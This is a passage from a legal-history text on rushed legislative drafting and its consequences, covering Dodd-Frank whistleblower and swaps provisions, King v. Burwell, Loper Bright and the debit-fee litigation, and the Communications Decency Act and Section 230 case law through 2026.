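The definition therefore leaves out employees who report only inside the company, while the third item seems to include them. An employee who loses a job and sues under Sarbanes-Oxley must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover lost pay. Under Dodd-Frank, the employee can go straight to court, has at least six years to do so and can recover double the lost pay.

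Daniel Berman, finance director of the advertising company Neo@Ogilvy, said he was fired for reporting accounting fraud within the company. He did not go to the SEC until about six months after his dismissal. In *Berman v. Neo@Ogilvy* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, allowed his Dodd-Frank claim by two votes to one.

Judge Jon Newman found that the third item was in neither the House bill nor the Senate bill. The conferees had added it near the end, and nothing in the record explained why. He was not surprised that nobody had noticed its mismatch with the definition, since the conferees were hurrying to merge two bills of hundreds of pages each. He also found that the third item would protect very few people if everyone had to report to the SEC first. He concluded that the two provisions together were ambiguous, and deferred to a 2011 SEC rule that protected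 people who reported internally.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the majority had deleted the words "to the Commission" from the definition. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had already read the law the same way in 2013.

The Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, had reported suspected violations to senior managers but never to the SEC. All nine justices ruled against him. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts must follow a statute's explicit definitions. She also cited a Senate committee report that described the programme's main aim as getting people to tell the SEC what they know. Because the text was clear, the Court did not defer to the SEC's rule.

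Ginsburg also found a use for the third item. It protects an employee who reports the same fraud to both the SEC and a manager when the manager, unaware of the SEC report, fires the employee for the internal complaint.

Newman was probably right about how the mismatch arose, but that does not settle which provision was the mistake. Whoever added the third item may have wanted to protect internal reporters and overlooked the definition. Or they may have meant only to protect the other disclosures of people who also go to the SEC, in which case there was no mistake. The record contains no explanation and is consistent with both accounts, and Ginsburg's reading had the advantage of leaving every word in place.

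In July 2019 the House voted 410 to 12 to protect whistleblowers who report internally, but the Senate did not take up the bill. The SEC amended its rules in 2020 to match the Supreme Court's reading.

### When purpose won

Three months before *Berman*, the Supreme Court had decided *King v. Burwell* (2015) the other way, putting a law's purpose ahead of the most natural reading of its words. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up online health insurance marketplaces, called exchanges. It called for each state to run one, and required the federal government to set up "such Exchange" where a state did not. It also subsidised insurance through tax credits, but the formula for them referred to insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". By 2015 the federal government was running the exchanges in 34 states. Read literally, the law gave residents of those states no credits,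 and about six million people stood to lose them.

The wording had survived partly because of timing. Senate leaders merged two committees' bills, and the Senate passed the result on 24 December 2009. Democrats then lost a special election in Massachusetts, and with it the sixtieth vote they needed to end debate on a revised bill. The House had to accept the Senate text without a conference committee reviewing all of it, and Congress could make only a few changes through a budget procedure.

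Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, noted that Congress had written key parts of the law behind closed doors and limited debate on much of it. He also noted that the text lacked the care one might expect in such important legislation. For example, it contains three different sections numbered 1563.

Roberts then gave reasons that did not depend on the history. He took the word "such" to suggest that a federal exchange was meant to stand in for the state's. Another provision limits the exchanges to residents of the state that "established" them, so under the literal reading the federal exchanges would have had no eligible customers. The law also required insurers to accept people who were already ill, so without credits many healthy people would leave the market, premiums would rise, and more healthy people would leave. Several states had suffered such collapses in the 1990s,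 and he thought Congress could not have meant to cause them across most of the country.

Justice Antonin Scalia objected to the remarks about care, writing that a law passed by voice vote with no deliberation binds judges as fully as one that Congress studied for years. He also pointed out that the phrase "established by the State" appears several times in the act, which makes a slip less likely.

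Ginsburg read a rushed text literally and Roberts did not, but a literal reading had different consequences in the two cases. The whistleblower programme still worked without internal reporters, and Congress had defined the disputed word. Roberts cited the rush in *King* to explain the poor wording, but he also had evidence that a literal reading would cripple the insurance market the law was meant to build and clash with other provisions. Judges seem to need evidence like that before they depart from the literal text, and a history of haste adds little without it.

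### Loper Bright

*NACS*, *Berman* and *King* all involved agencies' readings of statutes. The Supreme Court changed how much weight courts give such readings in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen brought the case. A 1976 law lets the government place observers on fishing boats but does not say whether Atlantic herring boats have to pay for them. The fisheries agency decided that they did, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and the lower courts deferred to it under *Chevron*.

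Roberts, again writing for six justices, based the ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts reviewing an agency's action to decide "all relevant questions of law". Under *Chevron*, courts had treated an unclear statute as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to choose its meaning. Roberts called this a fiction, because many ambiguities are unintentional. He wrote that a statute has one best meaning, which judges must find with their usual tools. An agency's view carries more weight if the agency adopted it when the law was new and has kept to it since. Congress can still give an agency a choice, for example by telling it to define a term or by using a word such as "reasonable". Earlier decisions that relied on *Chevron* to uphold a particular rule remain precedents.

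Justice Elena Kagan wrote the dissent for the other three justices. She argued that some questions statutes raise are scientific or technical, such as when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein, and that Congress would rather have the agency answer them.

The fight over debit fees soon became a test of the change. Corner Post, a truck stop in Watford City, North Dakota, opened in 2018 and joined a lawsuit against the cap in 2021. Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the truck stop had sued in time. The case went back to Judge Daniel Traynor in North Dakota, who had to find the best reading of the words the D.C. Circuit had called ambiguous ten years earlier.

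The Fed now argued that its own reading of the amendment was the best one, not that the amendment was ambiguous, since ambiguity no longer helped its case. It also cited a section of the surrounding statute which says that nothing there affects "the deference that a court affords" to the Fed's interpretations of the amendment. Traynor held that this section did not require judges to defer.

The judge dismissed the debate about "which" as unhelpful, because Congress had used "which", "that" and commas inconsistently throughout the amendment. He compared the text to a funnel that opens with a broad grant of power and then narrows it with instructions on what the Fed must and must not consider. On this reading, the Fed may count only the incremental cost of authorization, clearance and settlement. In August 2025 he set aside the Fed's cap but left it in force during the appeal.

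The American Bankers Association and its allies filed a brief asking the Eighth Circuit to reverse Traynor's ruling, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Eighth Circuit to reverse vacatur* (2026). Durbin filed a brief for the other side, and his office's *Durbin Files Amicus Brief* (2026) repeats his view that the Fed had counted costs the amendment did not allow.

At the Eighth Circuit's hearing in May 2026, Judge David Stras said the case would probably depend on the meaning of "incremental costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Debit Card Swipe Fee Appeal Hinges on Permitted Bank Costs* (2026). The Fed had declined to define that term in 2011. On 26 October the court ruled unanimously that the Fed must rewrite the cap and faulted it for "considering what it was supposed to ignore", as KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck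 stop* (2026) reports. The ruling takes effect only after the Fed has had a chance to appeal.

Meanwhile, a federal judge in Kentucky had upheld the same cap against a challenge by Linney's Pizza, a restaurant. The restaurant appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which was due to hear the case in October 2026 (Pizzolato, 2026, *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*). In its brief, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) still relied on the "which" clause.

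### What the change means for unclear clauses

Supporters of *Loper Bright* have a good argument about drafting mistakes. *Chevron* rested on the idea that Congress leaves gaps on purpose for agencies to fill. When a gap is a mistake, Congress made no such choice for a court to respect. Deference also let a law's meaning change with the pressure on the agency. The Fed took one view of the cost clauses in December 2010 and another seven months later, with billions of dollars at stake, and the D.C. Circuit would probably have accepted either.

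But the search for a single best meaning has not made the debit fee clause predictable. Leon, Traynor and the Eighth Circuit read it one way, the Kentucky judge read it the other way, and the D.C. Circuit thought both readings were possible. If the Sixth Circuit upholds the cap, a nationwide fee will require the Supreme Court or Congress to resolve the conflict between the circuits. Judges also have to decide what "incremental" means in cost accounting, and the Fed listed several possible definitions in 2011.

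Old rules have also become less secure. The D.C. Circuit's 2014 ruling is still a precedent, but it doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country. Since *Corner Post*, a business that opened long after the agency finished its rule can raise the question in one of those courts. An agency used to be able to repair a drafting mistake with a reasonable interpretation, as the SEC tried to do for internal whistleblowers. Now it may have to wait for Congress, which has not fixed the whistleblower provision.

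It is unclear how often deference decided such cases. *After Supreme Court Victory Opens Courthouse Doors, Corner Post Prevails on Remand*, from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports limits on agencies, suggests that Corner Post might have lost under *Chevron*. It almost certainly would have lost in the D.C. Circuit. But Leon ruled for the merchants while *Chevron* was in force, the Supreme Court gave the agencies no deference in *Digital Realty* or *King*, and the FCC lost three times over the word "impair". The end of deference probably matters most for mistakes like the debit fee clause, which leave two defensible readings and no obvious sign of which one Congress wanted.

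Negotiators can still protect a late clause by explicitly giving an agency a choice, but extra detail can undo that protection. Traynor wrote that the Fed might well have had the broad discretion it claimed if the Durbin Amendment had contained only its opening grant of power. He found that the amendment's list of costs to include and exclude removed that discretion.

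## The Communications Decency Act: one part struck down, one part enlarged

The Communications Decency Act is Title V of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained the network-sharing rules. The Senate and House had competing approaches to indecent material that children could find online. The Senate wanted to punish anyone who made such material available to a minor. The House preferred to leave the screening to parents and online services, and to protect the services from lawsuits. The conference committee included both approaches in the final law.

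In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of the Senate's ban. Five months later a federal appeals court read the House's part, now called Section 230, so broadly that lawyers still argue about whether Congress intended that reading.

### The Senate's ban

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, wrote the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee put an early version into the telecommunications bill after finishing its hearings. Exon then rewrote the text, and the Senate adopted it by 84 votes to 16 on 14 June 1995. To persuade his colleagues, he had shown them a blue binder of pornographic pictures printed from the internet. According to a history by Cox (2020), who wrote the rival House text, 52 per cent of the senators who voted for the ban had no internet connection.

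The Judiciary Committee did not hold its one-day hearing on "cyberporn" until July, after the vote. Senator Patrick Leahy complained there that the Senate had acted "willy-nilly", with no hearing and about an hour of debate.

### The House's alternative

Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, were responding to a court ruling. Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had sued the online service Prodigy for $200 million over an anonymous post that accused the firm of fraud. On 24 May 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy was responsible for the post as its publisher, because it had content rules and screened messages. In 1991 another New York court had cleared its competitor CompuServe, which did not review posts. A service was therefore legally safer if it did not moderate its boards.

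The House took up the Cox-Wyden amendment on 4 August, 72 days after the Prodigy ruling. The Congressional Record (1995) shows 20 minutes of debate. Nobody claimed the time set aside for opponents, so Wyden took it. The House adopted the amendment 420 to 4. It had no hearing of its own either.

Cox describes this vote as a resounding rebuke to Exon, but that slightly oversimplifies what happened. On the same day, the House also approved new criminal provisions on online obscenity as part of a larger package of changes to the bill. The digital-rights group EFF called these provisions inconsistent with the Cox-Wyden amendment and noted that Cox and Wyden both opposed them.

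### The conference keeps both

By December the conferees were choosing between two standards for the ban. Representative Rick White, a Washington Republican, proposed to cover only material "harmful to minors", a term that courts had already defined in cases about selling pornography. Exon's text covered anything "indecent". According to the Congressional Record's *Telecommunications Conference Proposals for Regulating Speech on the Internet* (1995), Leahy warned the Senate on 5 December that the conferees, none of whom sat on the Judiciary Committee, were creating new federal crimes, and he asked them not to rush. He mentioned a breast cancer survivor in Vermont whose profile America Online had deleted because it contained the word "breast".

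The conferees adopted White's proposal but replaced "harmful" with "indecent" at the last minute, his spokeswoman said. She added, "we are trying to come up with a definition of indecency" (RCFP, a press-freedom group, *Compromise reached on provisions in telecommunications bill*, 1995).

According to Cox, the ban survived because 84 senators had voted publicly against online pornography and could not easily reverse themselves. The Senate's negotiators also accepted his amendment. He says the simplest solution was to include both texts, which he calls "logrolling at its best". The House then allowed one hour of debate on the whole Telecommunications Act and waived all procedural objections. The Act passed 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate.

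The conferees also edited the Cox-Wyden text, and several of their small changes matter today.

| House text, August 1995 | Law, February 1996 | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Protects a service from liability for information from "an" information content provider | "another" information content provider | A company stays liable for what it writes itself |
| Covers services that people reach "via modem" | No mention of modems | The law covers phones and apps |
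| Denies the FCC any authority over internet content | Clause omitted | In 2020 the Trump administration asked the FCC to write rules interpreting Section 230 |
| Lets states enforce laws consistent with the section | Adds that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state laws | Supports the view that the section stops lawsuits, not only verdicts |

Cox and Wyden (2020) opposed the request to the FCC and told it that they had written their bill as a rebuke to the idea of the agency regulating online content. The FCC never adopted the rules.

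### Reno v. ACLU

The final ban made it a crime to send an "indecent" message to someone the sender knew was under 18, or to display "patently offensive" material in a way that made it available to minors. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups sued as soon as the president signed the act, and a special three-judge court in Philadelphia blocked the ban in June 1996.

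The Supreme Court agreed on 26 June 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven justices, and the other two would have saved only a small part of the ban. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The government may restrict radio and television more than print, partly because frequencies are scarce and broadcasts reach people unprepared. The internet has neither feature, so online speech gets the full protection of the First Amendment.
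2. The act used two different terms, "indecent" and "patently offensive", and defined neither. Someone who wrote about birth control or prison rape could not know whether the law covered the text, and a mistake could mean prison.
3. Adults have a right to indecent speech that is not obscene. A sender in 1996 had no affordable way to check ages, so the only safe course was to say nothing unfit for a child.
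4. Software that lets parents block material would protect children with less harm to adults. The government had not shown why that was not enough.

The Court considered the lack of hearings in the last step of its reasoning. Stevens noted that the main parts of the Telecommunications Act had gone through long committee hearings, while members had added the decency provisions afterwards, and he quoted Leahy's complaint. He wrote that the lack of detailed findings, or even hearings on the special problems of the Communications Decency Act, helped persuade the Court that the ban was not narrow enough.

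Haste counted against the law here, whereas it had made little difference in the cases on debit card fees and whistleblowers. The reason is that when Congress restricts speech because of its content, the government must justify the restriction, and a legislature that has held no hearings has little evidence to offer. The Court would probably have struck down the ban anyway because of its vague terms and the burden it placed on adults. A hearing might have warned Congress about both.

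The switch from "harmful" to "indecent" probably didn't decide the case either. Congress tried again in 1998 with a law against commercial web material "harmful to minors", and the courts never let it take effect. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes sites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is harmful to minors. Exon had argued in 1996 that the Philadelphia judges were wrong to treat the lack of age checks as permanent, because the internet's design could change, and he has turned out to be right about the technology. He was replying to Cannon's *The Legislative History of Senator Exon's Communications Decency Act* (1996), which presented the act's history as evidence that it was unconstitutional.

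The Court removed only the words it found unconstitutional. The ban on sending obscene material to minors stayed in force, and so did Section 230, which nobody had challenged.

### The key sentence of Section 230

The heart of Section 230 is a sentence of 26 words. It has three working parts:

- The protection belongs to any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". This includes websites, apps and internet providers, and also a person who forwards someone else's message.
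- A court may not treat them "as the publisher or speaker" of certain information.
- The information must come from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

A separate paragraph protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Federal crimes and intellectual property claims fall outside the section altogether.

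The middle part causes most of the trouble, because defamation law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was liable for a defamatory statement even if it didn't know the statement was defamatory. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know. Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors, which raises the question of whether a victim can still sue a website as a distributor if the website learns that a post is defamatory and leaves it up.

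### Zeran v. America Online

The question reached the courts almost at once. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the victims and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and repeatedly asked the company to take the posts down. He sued for negligence, arguing that America Online was liable as a distributor because he had told it about the posts.

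The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected Zeran's claim in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* on 12 November 1997. Chief Judge Harvie Wilkinson relied on a leading textbook that called distributors "secondary publishers". If a distributor is one kind of publisher, a ban on treating a service as a publisher also bans treating it as a distributor.

Wilkinson also gave practical reasons. If a complaint were enough to create liability, a service carrying millions of messages would have to investigate every complaint, and would find it easier to delete whatever anyone objected to. A service that looked for bad posts itself would know about more of them and face more liability, so it might stop looking. That would bring back the problem Prodigy had faced, which Congress had just solved.

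Courts across the country followed *Zeran* and applied it well beyond defamation, to negligence and many other claims. Within four months of the ruling, the Journal of Internet Law published an article titled *Zeran v. AOL: Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong* (1998).

### Did the courts exceed the plan?

*Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* (Rozenshtein, 2023) makes the fullest recent case against *Zeran*. The judge in the Prodigy case had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories, and Congress was responding to that decision, so "publisher" in Section 230 may well exclude distributors. The conference report's half-page on the section discusses only services that restrict access to material, and lists overruling the Prodigy decision as one purpose.

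Rozenshtein also doubts Wilkinson's claim that Congress wanted to keep government out of the internet, because the same title threatened people with prison for indecent speech. Justice Clarence Thomas made a related point in 2020, that Congress evidently had no objection to liability based on knowledge, since the act punished people who knowingly displayed indecent material to children.

The sponsors disagree. In his history, Cox says they meant to spare websites from having to monitor everything their users post, which the volume of messages made implausible even in the 1990s. He denies that the section was half of a bargain with Exon, and he thinks most courts have applied it faithfully. In 2020, the two sponsors told the FCC that they had the same aim of keeping regulators away from online speech.

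Lawmakers' statements about their own law 25 years later deserve some caution, as do Senator Durbin's remarks on the day of the debit card vote. But the 1995 debate supports much of what they said. Cox told the House that the amendment would protect services that screen material and establish that the United States did not want federal regulation of online content. Representative Bob Goodlatte said it would be wrong to make services such as Prodigy edit everything that reached their bulletin boards. Representative Zoe Lofgren compared Exon's approach to making the mailman liable for what is inside a plain brown envelope.

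The text supports the same conclusion. If Congress had wanted only to overrule the Prodigy decision, it could have forbidden courts to hold a service liable *because* it moderates. Rozenshtein accepts that the sentence Congress enacted goes further, and that the danger of discouraging moderation is the best argument for *Zeran*.

Nobody in the House's 20 minutes of friendly speeches, though, mentioned Zeran's situation, in which a victim has told the service about a particular post. Lofgren's comparison was to a mailman who doesn't know what is in the envelope. Cox says no company or lobbyist contacted him about the bill. If so, nobody with money at stake was pressing members to say what should happen after a complaint.

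The claim that the courts gave the clause an unplanned meaning is therefore weak for Cox and Wyden and stronger for Congress as a whole. *Zeran* fits the sponsors' stated aims, though it settled a question they had left open. It is much harder to say what the other members thought they were voting for. Wilkinson applied the purpose of the Cox-Wyden half to the whole law, while his critics rely on the Exon half. According to a footnote in *Reno*, the House members had offered their text as a substitute for Exon's, but the law contains both, so it has no single purpose for a judge to find.

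Congress has also had many chances to correct the courts. A House committee wrote in 2002 that the courts had interpreted Section 230 correctly, and Congress did not narrow it until 2018.

### Backpage and the 2018 exception

The pressure arose over Backpage, a classified advertising site on which traffickers sold sex with children. Three young women who had been trafficked on the site sued it, and in 2016 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that Section 230 barred their claims.

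Cox thinks that ruling was wrong about the third part of the key sentence. Since 2008, when the Ninth Circuit ruled against a flatmate-finding site that made users answer discriminatory questions, courts have held that a site loses its protection if it helps create the unlawful content. According to Cox, Backpage had edited ads and coached users in disguising them. But the women's lawyers had chosen not to argue that Backpage helped write the ads, so the judges could not consider that argument. When other victims did argue this in 2018, a court let a claim proceed.

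By then Congress had passed the law usually called FOSTA, by 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, Section 230 no longer bars claims under certain sex trafficking laws. FOSTA also made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution.

The Justice Department seized Backpage five days before the bill was signed. It could do so because Section 230 had never limited federal prosecutions. By March 2021, the department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision. Some sites withdrew whole services to avoid the legal risk. Craigslist closed its personal ads while the bill awaited the president's signature.

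### Gonzalez v. Google

A harder question is whether the section protects what a platform does with other people's posts. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. Her family sued Google because YouTube's software had recommended Islamic State videos. They argued that a recommendation is the platform's own act, even if someone else made the video.

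In a brief supporting Google, Cox and Wyden told the Supreme Court that they had written the section to suit any later technology and that companies were already recommending content in 1996, according to Gizmodo's *The Bipartisan Representatives Who Originally Wrote the Law Champion 230*.

At the hearing in February 2023, three justices said they were confused, and Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the Internet". In May the Court ruled for Twitter in a companion case, finding that hosting and recommending such posts did not amount to aiding the attack. The Gonzalez claims seemed to fail for the same reason, so the Court sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

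Lower courts have since divided over whether Section 230 protects the way platforms recommend and rank posts. In August 2024 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, let a mother sue TikTok after its software recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died trying it. The judges held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's ranking of posts.

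### Text written by AI

In March 2023 both sponsors of Section 230 told the Washington Post that it does not cover what a chatbot writes. Wyden said that the law protects sites that host and organise their users' speech, and has nothing to do with a company's own products. Cox argued from the law's definition that a company whose system helps to create the text is responsible for it at least "in part", so the text does not come from another provider. Justice Neil Gorsuch had made a similar remark at the *Gonzalez* hearing.

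This depends on the word "another", which the conferees added. Under the House's wording, a company could have argued that it was itself "an" information content provider and that the section protected its own text.

The other side can argue that a chatbot's answer may quote or closely summarise web pages that other people wrote. Search engines have long been protected when they display snippets of such pages, and the line between a snippet and a summary isn't obvious. The definition seems to support the sponsors' view when the system composes a false statement that appears in none of its sources. In a Georgia case of that kind, a radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. OpenAI won in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law.

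### Litigation and reform in late 2026

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most of the large platforms, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid being sued. The case, *California v. Meta*, concerned harm to young users. Under the ruling, a platform that loses an early motion to dismiss can't appeal until the case is over. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that an early exit was the main benefit of the law. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, expects long and costly lawsuits for small services as well as large ones. Both defend the section, but the cost they describe is real, and a small forum may settle a weak claim because it can't afford to fight the case to the end.

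A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta has asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. Plaintiffs in such cases argue that the product's design caused the harm, an approach that has had mixed results in court.

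Platforms still win some cases. In late July an appeals court kept Texas from enforcing a law that requires them to monitor and filter content. Judge James Ho dissented and argued for a much narrower Section 230. *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas* (Calvert, 2026) criticises his dissent.

Congress has moved more slowly than the courts. A House subcommittee heard testimony in May 2024 on a bill to end the section. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* lists many narrower proposals. One, a bipartisan bill that has reached the Senate's calendar, would let victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material.

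Opponents of repeal argue that it would help the companies it targets. Doctorow (2026), in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever*, points out that small, well-run communities are the most vulnerable to legal threats. After repeal, the First Amendment would still block some claims over the choice to host or remove speech, but Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, a study for Congress, conclude that it would probably protect platforms less than the section does now.

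## Clauses narrowed or repealed after enactment

Section 230 has survived many repeal bills, and some of the world's largest companies want to keep it. A clause that costs such companies money is easier to repeal.

When Congress passes a law after a crash or a scandal, voters are watching, and a member who sides with the industry takes a risk. A few years later, most voters have forgotten any given clause, and its sponsors may have left office. The companies still pay to comply with it every year, so they keep lawyers and lobbyists working on it. If they lack the votes to repeal it openly, a few lines changing it can still go into a bill that Congress has to pass, especially one that funds the government. Members then have to accept or reject the whole bill, as they do with a conference report.

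Four clauses of the Dodd-Frank Act lost much of their force after 2010, one of them through a spending bill. Only two of the four were late provisions.

| Clause | When negotiators settled it | First major weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Section 716, on banks' swaps trading | Last night of the conference, 24–25 June 2010 | December 2014, in a spending law |
| Volcker rule, on banks' own trading | Same night, including an allowance of 3 per cent | 2018 to 2020, by Congress and five agencies |
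| Section 939G, on credit rating agencies | In a House committee's bill by October 2009 | 22 July 2010, in a letter from a regulator's staff |
| $50 billion threshold for stricter supervision | In the Senate's bill by spring 2010 | May 2018, in a banking law |

### Section 716 and the spending bill

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on, for example, an interest rate, the price of oil or whether a borrower defaults. Large banks sell swaps to customers, often from the same company that holds insured deposits. In April 2010, Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, proposed cutting swap dealers off from Federal Reserve lending and deposit insurance. Ordinary banks can't do without these, so they would have had to "push out" their swap business into separate companies with their own capital. According to HuffPost, they would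 have had to raise tens of billions of dollars in capital.

Lincoln was fighting for re-election. The banks, the Senate Banking Committee and the Obama administration all spent weeks trying to soften her proposal, according to Harsch, who covered the conference for the farm-news service Agri-Pulse. In the last hours, Frank Lucas, a Republican conferee, urged his colleagues to replace it with a much milder House text. By five in the morning, the seventh day of talks was in its twentieth hour, according to *The Lincoln assassination*, an account in the trade publication Risk.net.

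The compromise kept the ban but let banks use swaps to hedge their own risks and continue dealing in swaps on anything a national bank may invest in, including interest rates, currencies and gold. The ban still covered swaps on shares, energy and farm products, and credit default swaps (insurance against a borrower's default) that did not go through a clearing house. The subject had been in the Senate bill for weeks, but the compromise came late and its exemptions were new.

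The Dodd-Frank text contained "an unusual number of ambiguities and apparent contradictions", according to Nazareth in *Dodd-Frank Act Finalizes Swap Pushout Rule*, a memorandum from the law firm Davis Polk. For example, the conferees added an exception for banks that sell a swap along with a loan, but its placement left unclear how much of the definition of "swap dealer" it qualified. Another sentence promised that taxpayers would bear no losses, but did not define a loss or provide a remedy.

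The conferees also mistakenly limited the exemptions to "insured depository institutions", which excluded most American branches of foreign banks because they have no deposit insurance. Hamilton (2010), a writer on securities law, pointed out that US policy since 1978 had been to treat those branches like domestic banks, and he blamed the mistake on the rush to finish. The Federal Reserve corrected it by rule in 2013.

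Banks had until July 2013 to comply, and regulators then gave them up to two more years. Citigroup helped write a bill to end most of the ban. The House passed it 292 to 122 in October 2013, but the Senate never took it up.

In December 2014, days before the government's funding ran out, House negotiators put the same change into a $1.1 trillion spending bill. American Banker's *Battle Over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters* reports that Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican Senator David Vitter tried to remove it. Their attempt failed. The White House objected to the change but wanted the bill passed. The House passed the bill 219 to 206 and the Senate 56 to 40. The bill also raised the most one person could give to a national party's committees from $97,200 to $777,600, according to MapLight's *Representatives Voting for Dodd-Frank Rollback Receive Millions from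 Top Wall Street Banks*.

President Obama signed the bill on 16 December 2014, seven months before the banks' extra time ran out. It was the first substantive amendment to the text of Dodd-Frank, according to Clifford Chance's *Rollback of Swap "Push-Out" Rule* (2015). The bill removed most of the clause, so banks now had to push out only certain swaps based on asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans. It also wrote into the statute the Federal Reserve's correction of a drafting mistake affecting foreign branches, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Pres. Obama Signs Bill Enacting Significant Amendments to Swaps Push-Out Requirements* (2014) explains.

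Critics saw the change as a favour to Wall Street. Mierzwinski's *Rider" Written By Citibank Would Allow Risky Swaps To Be Bailed Out*, a statement from the consumer group U.S. PIRG, condemned it as a backroom attack on taxpayer protections. But the original push-out clause had serious opponents outside the banks, including several regulators in 2010. The Center for Financial Stability's *Senate Approves Appropriations Bill Amending Swaps Push-Out Rule* (2014) called the clause arguably the worst provision in Dodd-Frank and said nobody had offered evidence that it would help. The American Banker opinion article *Dodd-Frank Change Won't Increase Risk of Taxpayer Bailouts* argued that the change would lower the cost of the swaps business and add little risk.

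The full ban never operated, so nobody can settle this from experience. The politics are clearer. By December 2014 Lincoln had lost her seat, and Christopher Dodd and Barney Frank, for whom the act is named, had retired. A majority of the House openly supported the change in 2013, but it got through the Senate only as part of a spending bill.

### The Volcker rule

Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to stop banks with insured deposits from speculating with their own money. He asked Congress to ban them from proprietary trading, in which a bank trades for its own profit rather than for customers, and from investing in hedge funds or private equity funds.

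Congressional Research Service's *The "Volcker Rule"* (2010) compares the proposed versions of the rule. The House bill only allowed the Federal Reserve to ban proprietary trading at the most important financial companies. The Senate bill required regulators to write a ban, but let a council of regulators modify it first. Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin proposed a stricter text that wrote the ban into the statute. The Senate never voted on it, but the conferees adopted its approach, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2010).

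Lawmakers also weakened the Volcker rule. To win the vote of Scott Brown, a Massachusetts Republican, Dodd proposed on 24 June to let banks keep a small stake in hedge funds and private equity funds, according to Truthout's *Lawmakers Move to Curb Risky Trading by Commercial Banks*. The panel was still debating the rule early on Friday, International Business Times' *Banks win fund exemption in toughened Volcker rule* reported. Brown voted for the final bill, which passed the Senate 60 to 39 in July.

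The allowance has two limits (Tahyar, 2010, *Senate-House Conference Agrees on Final Volcker Rule*). A bank must cut its share of any fund to 3 per cent within a year of the fund's start, and its total stake in all such funds may not exceed 3 per cent of its Tier 1 capital, the core money that absorbs losses. A bank with $100 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore keep up to $3 billion in these funds.

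Five agencies issued the detailed rules together on 10 December 2013, more than two years after the deadline of about October 2011. The hardest task was separating forbidden bets from market making, in which a dealer holds securities so that customers can buy them at once. The statute allows market making as long as the dealer's stock does not exceed the "reasonably expected near term demands" of its customers. Since a bet and a dealer's stock can look identical, the agencies presumed that any position a bank held for less than 60 days was a bet unless the bank showed otherwise. Volcker complained in 2011 that he would have preferred something much simpler.

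In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with no more than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker Rule. In 2019 the agencies dropped the presumption that positions held for less than 60 days were proprietary trades, and instead presumed that positions held for longer were not. On 25 June 2020, ten years after the conferees finished negotiating the law, the agencies let banks invest in more kinds of fund, including venture capital funds.

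The ban still led the large banks to close their proprietary trading desks. But the agencies and Congress loosened the parts that restricted banks, while leaving unchanged both 3 per cent limits, which were a last-minute concession to the banks. Much of the loosening came through ordinary rulemaking, which required no vote in Congress.

### Section 939G and the rating agencies

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage bonds that later failed. A company must file a registration statement before selling bonds to the public. American law makes experts liable for mistakes in that document unless they can show they took proper care, but they must first consent to the use of their names. Since 1982, SEC Rule 436(g) had exempted the main rating agencies.

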